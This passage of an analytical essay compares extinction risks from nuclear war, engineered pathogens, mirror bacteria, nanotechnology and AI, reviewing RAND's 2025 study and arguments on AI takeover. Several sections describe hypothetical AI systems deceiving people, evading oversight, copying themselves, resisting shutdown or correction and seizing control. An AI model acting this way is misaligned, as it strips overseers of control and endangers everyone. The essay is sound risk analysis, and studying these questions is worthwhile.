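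In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the team had chosen a lightly built suburb with too little fuel for a firestorm. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where the sun lifted it much as the models predict. But those fires injected at most 0.02 teragrams of soot, 7,500 times less than the largest war scenario. They support the claim that soot rises and lingers, but are little help in estimating how much soot a burning city would produce.

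In the largest scenario, all 4,400 warheads also hit urban targets. That is about 45% of the warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026 and twice the number on high alert. A real war plan would presumably aim many of them at missile silos and airfields instead. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thought the extreme estimates of nuclear winter were "plausibly exaggerated".

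Arsenals may grow now that New START has expired. An earlier treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. Larger arsenals would make it easier for a war to produce 150 teragrams of soot. Beyond that point, extra weapons would add less soot because the largest cities would already have burned.

### Engineered pathogens

A pathogen copies itself, so a small release could in principle spread around the world. Killing everyone is much harder. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) write in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that the disease would have to spread to remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and defeat detection, treatment and other countermeasures. Evolution may also limit the death toll, since there is often a trade-off between how deadly a natural disease is and how well it spreads.

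A pandemic that killed 800 million people would be by far the worst disaster in history, but 90% of humanity would survive it. Vermeer points out that even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That calculation assumes everyone catches the disease, but communities that heard about it in time would isolate themselves.

Still, disease has come close to wiping out whole peoples. European diseases reached Native Americans who had no immunity, often several at once, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite population losses of 86% among the Massachusett and 98% among the Western Abenaki. Disease has also driven some amphibian species and one mammal, a rat on Christmas Island, to extinction. The Native American losses show that natural diseases can kill a far larger share of a population than the Black Death did, though a 98% loss worldwide would still leave 160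 million people.

Some diseases are extreme in how easily they spread, how often they kill or how well they resist treatment, but no known disease is extreme in all three. The worry is that biotechnology could create one that is. There is no evidence that any state has tried to build a weapon that could threaten the whole species. Histories of biological warfare from 1915 to 2000 record 18 cases in which states used or may have used biological weapons, the worst of which killed an estimated 30,000 people.

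Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways. The first uses an informal survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The other two multiply historical rates by assumptions about the worst cases.

| Method | Chance of extinction from engineered disease |
|---|---|
| Median answer in the 2008 survey | 2% by 2100 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% per century |
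| Power law fitted to terrorism | 0.014% per century |
| Power law fitted to war | 0.005% per century |

The research estimate starts from a risk assessment for the US government, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from certain American experiments at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse. They then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, and supposed that one such pandemic in 10,000 ends in existential catastrophe:

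$$(0.002\%\text{ to }0.1\%) \times 2 \times 4 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}\text{ to }8 \times 10^{-7}\text{ a year}$$

They call the 1 in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", and it determines most of the answer. The frequency of pandemics may be too low as well. If either the 1977 influenza or Covid came from research, that is at least one such pandemic in about 50 years, or 2% a year, against a maximum of 0.8% in the model. (Neither pandemic need have come from the kind of experiment the model covers.)

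For terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law in which the chance that an attack kills at least $x$ people is $x^{-0.5}$. At five billion deaths this is about 0.000014. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks that large lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. But the formula applies to attacks that kill at least one person, and only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents behind the one-a-year figure caused any deaths. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the risk to about 3 in 100 million a year. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years, and assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of wars that kill more than five billion people and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. Both estimates extend a curve far past the data, as Grilo's war estimates do.

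Millett and Snyder-Beattie present these estimates as rough guesses. They regard the historical models as conservative, because none accounts for technology that gives many more people access to advanced weapons. They add that doubt about a very low estimate is usually a reason to raise it, much as Clare argued against Grilo.

### The argument over Ord's 1 in 30

Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30, more than 200 times the highest of the historical estimates. The estimates aren't quite comparable, because Ord also counted the permanent collapse of civilisation. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University according to Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, thinks there is almost no support for Ord's figure.

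In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that most events have a vanishingly small chance of ending humanity, so anyone who proposes a figure as high as 1 in 30 should support it with a detailed argument. He looks for that argument in Ord's chapter. Ord describes laboratory escapes, but the US government's thousand-page assessment of risky pathogen research modelled at most 80 million deaths. Ord also describes the size of the Soviet weapons programme but leaves out how little it achieved. Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord warns that more people will gain access to dangerous techniques, but Thorstad cites specialists who regard this fear as a myth and expect any real attack to use a mediocre pathogen and crude methods. Thorstad also disputes the claim that Aum Shinrikyo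 wanted to destroy humanity.

Thorstad reads the rest of the argument as two rhetorical questions about what happens once such people can cause a pandemic. He adds that society has become better at fighting disease. Simple public health measures may have cut Covid cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and vaccines followed.

Some of Thorstad's argument is persuasive. A reader who starts with an estimate of 1 in 10,000 will find little in Ord's chapter, as Thorstad describes it, to raise that estimate to 1 in 30. But several replies to Thorstad are persuasive too. One commenter pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, so the relevant biology includes that of 2085. Nobody can have empirical evidence about amateur biology in 2085, so we can infer little about the danger from its absence. A Soviet-sized programme would also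 be much more capable with 2085 technology than with 1985 science. The same commenter objected to Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repeats of Covid wouldn't end civilisation. Covid killed far fewer than 5% of those infected, and the worry is about much deadlier pandemics.

Another reader replied that vaccines and protective equipment will improve over the same period, so the net effect isn't obvious, and that Ord's number still looked ad hoc. That seems fair. Critics also questioned Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical, because much of the support for it came from a few research groups.

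The disagreement is largely about where to start when good evidence is lacking. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* notes that engineers have already made enzymes that catalyse reactions new to biology, and argues that it would be optimistic to expect only familiar dangers from such an unexplored field. Thorstad starts from the record of past disease and asks for a specific reason to depart from it. But showing that Ord hasn't justified his estimate of 1 in 30 isn't enough to support an estimate of one in a million.

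*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a later post from the biosecurity team at the funder Coefficient Giving, appears under the initials of Andrew Snyder-Beattie. The writer, whose views are much closer to Ord's, now thinks that biological threats, even exotic ones, are unlikely to kill everyone directly, and that most of the existential risk probably comes from indirect routes. For example, a pandemic might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild industry, or an AI might use biological weapons as part of a takeover.

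The post starts from the physical limits on any attack. A biological weapon has to harm people's bodies, their food or the habitability of the planet. If all photosynthesis stopped, the oxygen would last more than 1,000 years. If every crop vanished, factories could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive. That leaves human infection, to which the writer assigns more than 95% of the risk. People can block infection with respirators and filtered air without knowing which pathogen they face, and they can escape many diseases by staying apart. This is a stronger reason than Thorstad's to lower the estimated risk of extinction, because it would hold even if weapons became much better. But it depends on people having the equipment and recognising the danger in time.

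### Mirror bacteria

Staying away from other people wouldn't help against an organism that lived in soil and dust. This is the main reason some biologists treat mirror bacteria as a separate kind of threat.

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each of its main building blocks, such as right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems work partly by fitting molecules together, and mirror-image molecules may not fit. The microbes and viruses that normally prey on bacteria would have the same difficulty.

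On 12 December 2024 *Science* published a call to halt work towards creating mirror bacteria. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 38 scientists made the call, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and backed it with a 299-page technical report. Some had worked towards mirror life themselves. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of an American workshop, summarises their central worry that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and cause disease in all of them.

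An engineered virus needs hosts, so it runs out of them when people isolate themselves or die. A bacterium that could feed and multiply outdoors would still be there when survivors came out, and it might attack crops and wild plants at the same time as people. Nobody would have to intend harm, since a single accidental escape from a laboratory might be enough.

The scenario also has weak points. Much of the food available in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror organism. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* acknowledges that usable nutrients are relatively scarce, but argues that mirror populations might still grow because they would have few natural predators. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to test this with, or a safe way to do it. For everyone to die, the bacteria would have to spread through nearly every environment, kill nearly everyone exposed to them, and defeat every group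 that tried to protect itself. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, the writer no longer assumes that survival would take something like spacesuits and airlocks, and now thinks that existing respirators and good air filters could probably protect a household, and that protecting tens of millions of people, including essential workers, might be affordable.

No laboratory is close to making a mirror bacterium. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think doing so is more than 10 years away and expect it to be very expensive. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. The signatories of the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria.

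Scientists have held several meetings since the warning, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and another in Manchester later that year. They largely agree that nobody should make a living mirror microbe. They disagree mostly about the research leading up to it, because mirror molecules on their own could make useful medicines. Ireland (2026) says in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes a push for outright bans or heavy restrictions.

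Institutions have responded quickly to the risk from mirror cells, which no one has made yet. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization called catastrophic harm plausible in questions and answers published in February 2026. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't fund such work. None of these steps binds a laboratory determined to go ahead. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a code of conduct as a step towards stronger government action. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties now because both take so long.

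Mirror bacteria are probably the best candidate for a biological danger that could kill everyone directly. They may also be one of the easier dangers to avoid, because no country or company seems to need them and there are many years left to stop their development.

### Why nanotechnology stopped worrying people

An earlier generation also worried about self-copying machines. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build objects atom by atom. He warned that if such machines could also copy themselves using ordinary matter, they might outcompete living things and consume the natural world. This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

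Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a large audience in a 2000 essay for *Wired*. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Joy feared the new technologies would need only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause a disaster. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

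Martin Rees, a British astronomer, raised similar fears in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe him as giving humanity about a 50% chance of extinction, largely because of such technologies. Rees actually wrote that present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century, which is a milder claim because civilisation could fall without everyone dying.

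Concern about grey goo faded for several reasons. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in a public exchange with Drexler that machines could never handle individual atoms as freely as the idea required. Drexler disagreed, but came to think that grey goo was a distraction. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that a fixed factory would make things more efficiently than a swarm of free-roaming machines. They also argued that nobody would accidentally build a machine that could feed itself in the wild, because it would be extremely hard to design and have little commercial use. Meanwhile, "nanotechnology" came to mean coatings, fine powders and computer chips.

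None of this proves that such machines are impossible. Bacteria are self-copying molecular machines, and mirror bacteria raise much of the same fear in a form that biologists can study. Concern faded mainly because the technology didn't arrive, but it could still arrive if research became much faster. According to Vermeer, some people who expect a superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity still name nanotechnology as the tool it would use.

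### RAND's test of whether an AI could do it

Most of the obstacles above depend on the attacker making mistakes and stopping when the war ends or the group falls apart. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether a hostile AI could overcome those obstacles. Vermeer, who led the work, explains that the team studied only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

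The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. They did not count a societal collapse as extinction, however terrible it was.

The hypothesis held up for nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could put AI into its nuclear chain of command, AI could deceive the people who decide on a launch, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to kill everyone. According to Vermeer, setting off every warhead over the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that killed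 the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team was less sure about pathogens. Vermeer says a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The AI would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves. By then it would probably have lost the power stations and data centres it ran on, because the people who maintained them would be dead. But in the report itself, the team could neither call extinction by this route likely nor rule it out.

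The clearest threat came through the climate. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far stronger than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable, which ordinary carbon dioxide emissions wouldn't do. The report called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but didn't establish how AI would be instrumental. Somebody would have to run an enormous chemical industry without inspectors noticing its purpose, and also hide the warming.

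RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without human maintenance

Scribner reported in September 2026 that AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before it could threaten everyone. The fourth item on RAND's list may be the hardest, since it requires robots that can run an economy. It is also the item AI companies and robot makers have the strongest commercial reasons to supply.

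The routes could be combined. A pathogen wouldn't need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the remaining population centres, and the survivors of any collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. This makes separate assessments of each weapon less reassuring. Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Mirror bacteria, which the article doesn't discuss, might be an exception.

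The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, criticized the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a superintelligent AI needn't limit itself to three methods devised by less intelligent people. It also argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. In the group's view, an AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill the rest of humanity by any means, over as many years as it liked.

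One reader replied that the group should have offered a concrete method that RAND had missed, and that RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone. The reader is right about the study's scope, but the group's criticism still matters for interpreting the results. RAND tested whether an AI could exterminate people who were free to hide, isolate themselves and fight back. If people had already lost control to the AI, most of the obstacles RAND found would be much smaller.

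## Arguments for ranking AI above or below other threats

The obstacles that RAND found would matter less to an enemy that could keep pursuing the survivors of its initial attack, and this is one common argument for ranking AI first.

### An enemy that adapts

A hostile AI could look for people who survived its first attack, work out how they were protecting themselves and try something else, which a bomb or a virus can't do. If it can do this, its attack is more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear war or pandemic that kills as many people at the start.

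*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) calls the AI 2027 scenario "at once fastidious and fan-fictional". In the scenario, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and most people die within hours. The few survivors include sailors and people in bunkers. An AI that still had working machines could go after these survivors, whom a virus might never reach.

The usual argument against extinction by AI is that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the 2022 tournament who thought this was perhaps the most common argument made there. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in control could take as long as it liked. This is a good reply if the AI has already won, but an AI that attacked earlier would have to win before people destroyed the computers it ran on.

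People can adapt too, and a government at war could hunt down survivors. But governments usually fight for territory or security and have no reason to continue until everyone is dead. Viruses evolve, but evolution favours strains that spread well, whether or not they kill the last few people.

The argument is fairly strong, but it is only a reason to think that an AI catastrophe, once begun, is more likely to end in extinction. It doesn't show that such a catastrophe is likely to begin. The superforecasters' figures for AI and nuclear war fit this distinction.

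### Soares's default argument

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, has an argument about how likely the catastrophe is. Soares gave it in answer to a question on an online forum about whether AI was a greater threat than engineered pandemics:

1. It is hard to wipe out humanity without aiming to. Nuclear war, climate change and very bad natural pandemics look like global catastrophes at most.
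2. Designing a pandemic to kill everyone might be easier than building AI that matches people, but nobody puts vast resources into doing it.
3. Companies do put vast resources into building such AI, billions of dollars a year when Soares wrote.
4. If they succeed, then by default they will have made something that pursues an arbitrary aim, and human extinction will be a useful step towards it.

Soares concludes that AI will cause human extinction if everyone carries on as they are, whereas most other ways for humanity to end need something bizarre, such as a large, competent and secret death cult with state funding.

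The comparison of resources is the best part of this. For any technology that could kill everyone,

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{somebody builds it}) \times P(\text{it kills everyone, once built})$$

Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody builds superhuman AI this century, and a 0.1% chance that somebody builds a pathogen designed to kill everyone. Even if the pathogen were certain to work, AI would be the greater threat if, once built, it had more than a 1 in 900 chance of killing everyone. Someone quite optimistic about AI could still accept that the chance is that high.

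The forum user who had asked the question doubted that the gap in resources was so large, because outsiders wouldn't know whether some armed forces, perhaps North Korea's, were spending as much on biological weapons as the leading AI companies spent on AI, or a hundredth as much. But a weapons programme isn't an attempt to kill everyone, as the Soviet case showed. The user still thought AI was more hazardous than biological weapons, because companies, states and charities would all want to use it, but thought the difference was smaller than Soares implied.

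The claim that disaster is the default needs much more support than the spending figures provide. Companies are paying for AI that customers can use, and an AI that killed those customers would be a failure by the companies' own standards. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasons for expecting that failure. People can't specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever aim the AI ends up with, it will have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop anyone from changing that aim (a claim known as instrumental convergence). If the AI can also improve itself, it may become far more capable than people before they discover the mistake, and then resist their attempts to correct it.

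Each step is plausible, but instrumental convergence shows only that power would be useful to an AI, not that the AI would fight everyone to get it. Soares's questioner imagined an AI whose aim was to make money from a steel factory. Taking over an iron mine, or even a country, might help it, but trying to exterminate humanity would take more resources than any other option and would probably get the AI destroyed. How convincing this is depends on the AI's power, because such an attack would be an enormous risk for an AI roughly as capable as people but might carry little risk for one that greatly outclassed them.

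### A catastrophe that leaves people alive

The questioner thought the steel-making AI would be more likely to enslave a large part of humanity than to kill it. Another participant replied that this would already be an existential catastrophe. People who remained free could build a rival AI, so the steel-making AI would have good reason to take away everyone's freedom, and humanity might never get it back.

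The argument from permanence holds that a larger share of AI catastrophes would be permanent than of nuclear wars or pandemics. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, survivors could begin to rebuild with nothing trying to stop them. After an AI takeover, they would face a stronger opponent and depend on what it decided to do with them, much as chimpanzees now depend on people. This difference raises AI's rank on any measure that counts the loss of humanity's future as well as deaths.

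One reply is that a takeover might not last. The AI's machines could fail, or several AI systems could fight one another and leave people some room. A takeover might also be less terrible than it sounds. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe an AI that runs the world's government but otherwise leaves people to flourish. They count that as survival because people would still make meaningful choices about their own lives. Under Ord's definition, it could well be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would no longer decide its own future. People who agree about what the AI would do could therefore rank the threat differently because they define catastrophe differently.

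Other threats could also do permanent harm. A war might cause a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a human dictatorship with good enough surveillance might last indefinitely. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today also has little reason to change their ranking because of permanence.

### An AI with every other weapon

A capable AI could kill people using methods that already exist. Scribner describes a rogue system that copies itself, evades oversight and then either develops biological or chemical weapons or launches a cyberattack that cripples essential infrastructure. Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence could break into the systems that control weapons of mass destruction, so no one would need to give it access.

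The risk from AI could be smaller than all the other risks combined, even if an AI could use every weapon people have and perhaps some they don't. Having more methods would make a hostile AI more dangerous, but the risk also depends on how likely such an AI is to exist. The risk of a pandemic started by people also includes cases in which no AI takes part.

Because the threats overlap, removing a weapon protects people from any human or AI that might have used it. Vermeer made this point in Scientific American in 2025, calling for fewer nuclear weapons, limits on chemicals that heat the planet and better monitoring for pandemics, because these would reduce extinction risk with or without AI. An AI that designed its own weapons could get around some of these measures, but it would have fewer ready-made weapons to seize.

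### Known mechanisms and unproven steps

Vermeer also said that pandemics and nuclear war were "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". People know how bombs and diseases kill, because both have done so. An AI takeover would require several things that nobody has seen: someone must build a superhuman AI, and it must have aims that conflict with human survival, escape control, and defeat everyone who resists. Since a sequence of events is never more likely than its least likely step, the known dangers should rank higher.

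Four AI researchers make a detailed case of this kind in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then ask how one species has driven another to extinction. Species have done this by competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment, and the researchers argue that AI isn't in a position to do any of these. They say AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. It would presumably have reason to preserve people, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. They argue that people would become dispensable only if the whole economy were automated, from mines to chip factories, and that robots are improving much more slowly than software.

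They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed off three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is good evidence against any simple law of intelligence, but it isn't very comforting. The plants did this without hostility, by changing the conditions other species lived in, and a large machine economy might do the same.

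Their point that AI depends on people is stronger. An AI would probably have to wait, or keep some people alive to work for it, until machines could maintain themselves. That would delay extinction, but it would not prevent an AI from taking control in the meantime.

Ranking threats by whether their mechanisms are known works well for global catastrophe but much less well for extinction. The known mechanisms of nuclear war explain how it could kill billions of people, but killing everyone would also take several steps that nobody has seen.

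The result for AI also depends on the probability given to each step. Five steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 33%, while five at 30% give about 0.2%. An AI might reach the same outcome through a different chain of events, so ruling out one chain doesn't rule out the outcome.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. This shows that a poorly understood danger can be real, but not that most are. Grey goo, for example, hasn't arrived.

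### Chances to correct mistakes

A nuclear war could begin and end in an afternoon. AI develops over years, and its makers can test it as they go. Richards and colleagues therefore expect people to notice if AI becomes a serious threat and to have time to respond. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to switch it off.
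2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that if an AI tried to kill people, they would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential risk, though mostly through deliberate misuse.

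Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence are nearly useless. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, copy itself to many places and embed itself in power grids, so that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build it, but that would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. New abilities have sometimes surprised developers, and none of the leading companies joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

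This reply assumes that superintelligence arrives before people have learned much from weaker systems. If progress is gradual, there may be years in which AI systems are capable enough to cause visible harm but too weak to stop people from correcting them. The incidents of 2026 were of that kind, and Anthropic found them and tightened its controls. This chance to correct mistakes early is an advantage AI has over nuclear war, where nobody can rehearse the full event. How much it helps depends on whether corrections made to weak systems still hold in stronger ones.

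People may also give up control to machines voluntarily, without being deceived by them. The Soviet Union, for example, designed a system called Dead Hand to launch nuclear retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They start from an argument for doom with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one premise is false, and the paper describes four main ways that one could be false.

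In a *technical plateau*, AI never becomes powerful enough to be a threat because the science turns out to be too difficult. The plateau would have to rule out more than superintelligence, because millions of systems only as capable as people, running much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough to destroy humanity. It would also have to last, and Cappelen and colleagues have a few thousand years in mind.

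In a *cultural plateau*, a worldwide ban stops AI progress. Each company and country would gain by continuing while the others stopped, so agreement would be hard to reach and keep. A serious accident could make a ban more likely, as nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Safety research may also leave people exposed to a worse disaster later if it prevents an accident that would have frightened governments into a ban.

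*Alignment* means that powerful AI does not aim to destroy people. An AI that was indifferent to people would meet this definition, but it might still compete with them for energy and materials or resist their attempts to control it. If it left for space, companies would build another one that was more useful to them.

In the last story, *oversight*, some AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people always detect and disable them. The main difficulty is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an inspector or an off switch, and even small chances of failure add up over thousands of years.

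The paper treats these as four layers of protection, so humanity perishes only if all of them fail. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the chances that each layer works, given that the earlier ones have failed, then

$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

The paper works this out for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
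| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist about each layer, and so estimates a chance of doom 6,561 times lower. Someone who thinks AI is a minor threat can use the survival stories to explain why, but Cappelen and colleagues think each story faces such serious difficulties that the chance of doom is at least about 5%. If there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, there must be more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works to keep the chance of doom below 5%.

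The method is a useful check on vague optimism, but it makes the pessimistic assumption that destruction is certain if all four layers fail. A fifth independent layer with a 50% chance of working would halve every figure in the last column. But multiplying separate 50% estimates for each layer would give too low a risk, because the layers could fail together. For example, competition between companies could prevent a ban and also lead them to neglect alignment and oversight.

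A 5% chance over thousands of years is also weaker evidence about the ranking than it seems, because a background risk of only 0.01% a year adds up to about 18% over 2,000 years. The paper also counts near-extinction and the loss of people's autonomy as doom, so its figures cover more than extinction.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some writers think it is a mistake to rank AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as separate threats, as all of these arguments do, because people could use AI to discover more weapons.

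Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. People have drawn many of both, and the results have been very good overall. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care.

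Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that making a bomb would be so difficult. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that world, Szilard couldn't have kept the discovery secret, because other physicists would have made it too, and governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and other people would have destroyed more, until little was left of urban life.

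The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough from its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, the world has no dependable way to solve its worst problems of cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. This threshold is slightly higher than the usual 10% for a global catastrophe but far lower than extinction.

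Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could do this.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass and metal |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using their destructive power | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
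| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody notices in time | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Hidden dangers are more realistic than the last example suggests. Before the first nuclear test, scientists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. In 1954, scientists expected an American hydrogen bomb test to yield six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. A similar oversight in the earlier calculation could have led to a global catastrophe.

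In a note to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible case of his type 2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. AI could therefore be a "black ball" (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it) if developers lose control of it, and it could also help people discover others.

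For type 1, the size of the apocalyptic residual matters less than one might expect. If one person in a million belongs to it, about 8,000 such people are alive. Bostrom thinks halving that number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need thousands of attackers to devastate the world or just one. If the number needed could lie anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers covers only a small part of that range, since a factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

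Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Even if it is true, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed. Better defences could close a vulnerability, and people could try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. A general solution would require much stronger global government and policing thorough enough to stop nearly every attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 a person each year this would cost less than 1% of world output. Such a system could make a tyranny permanent.

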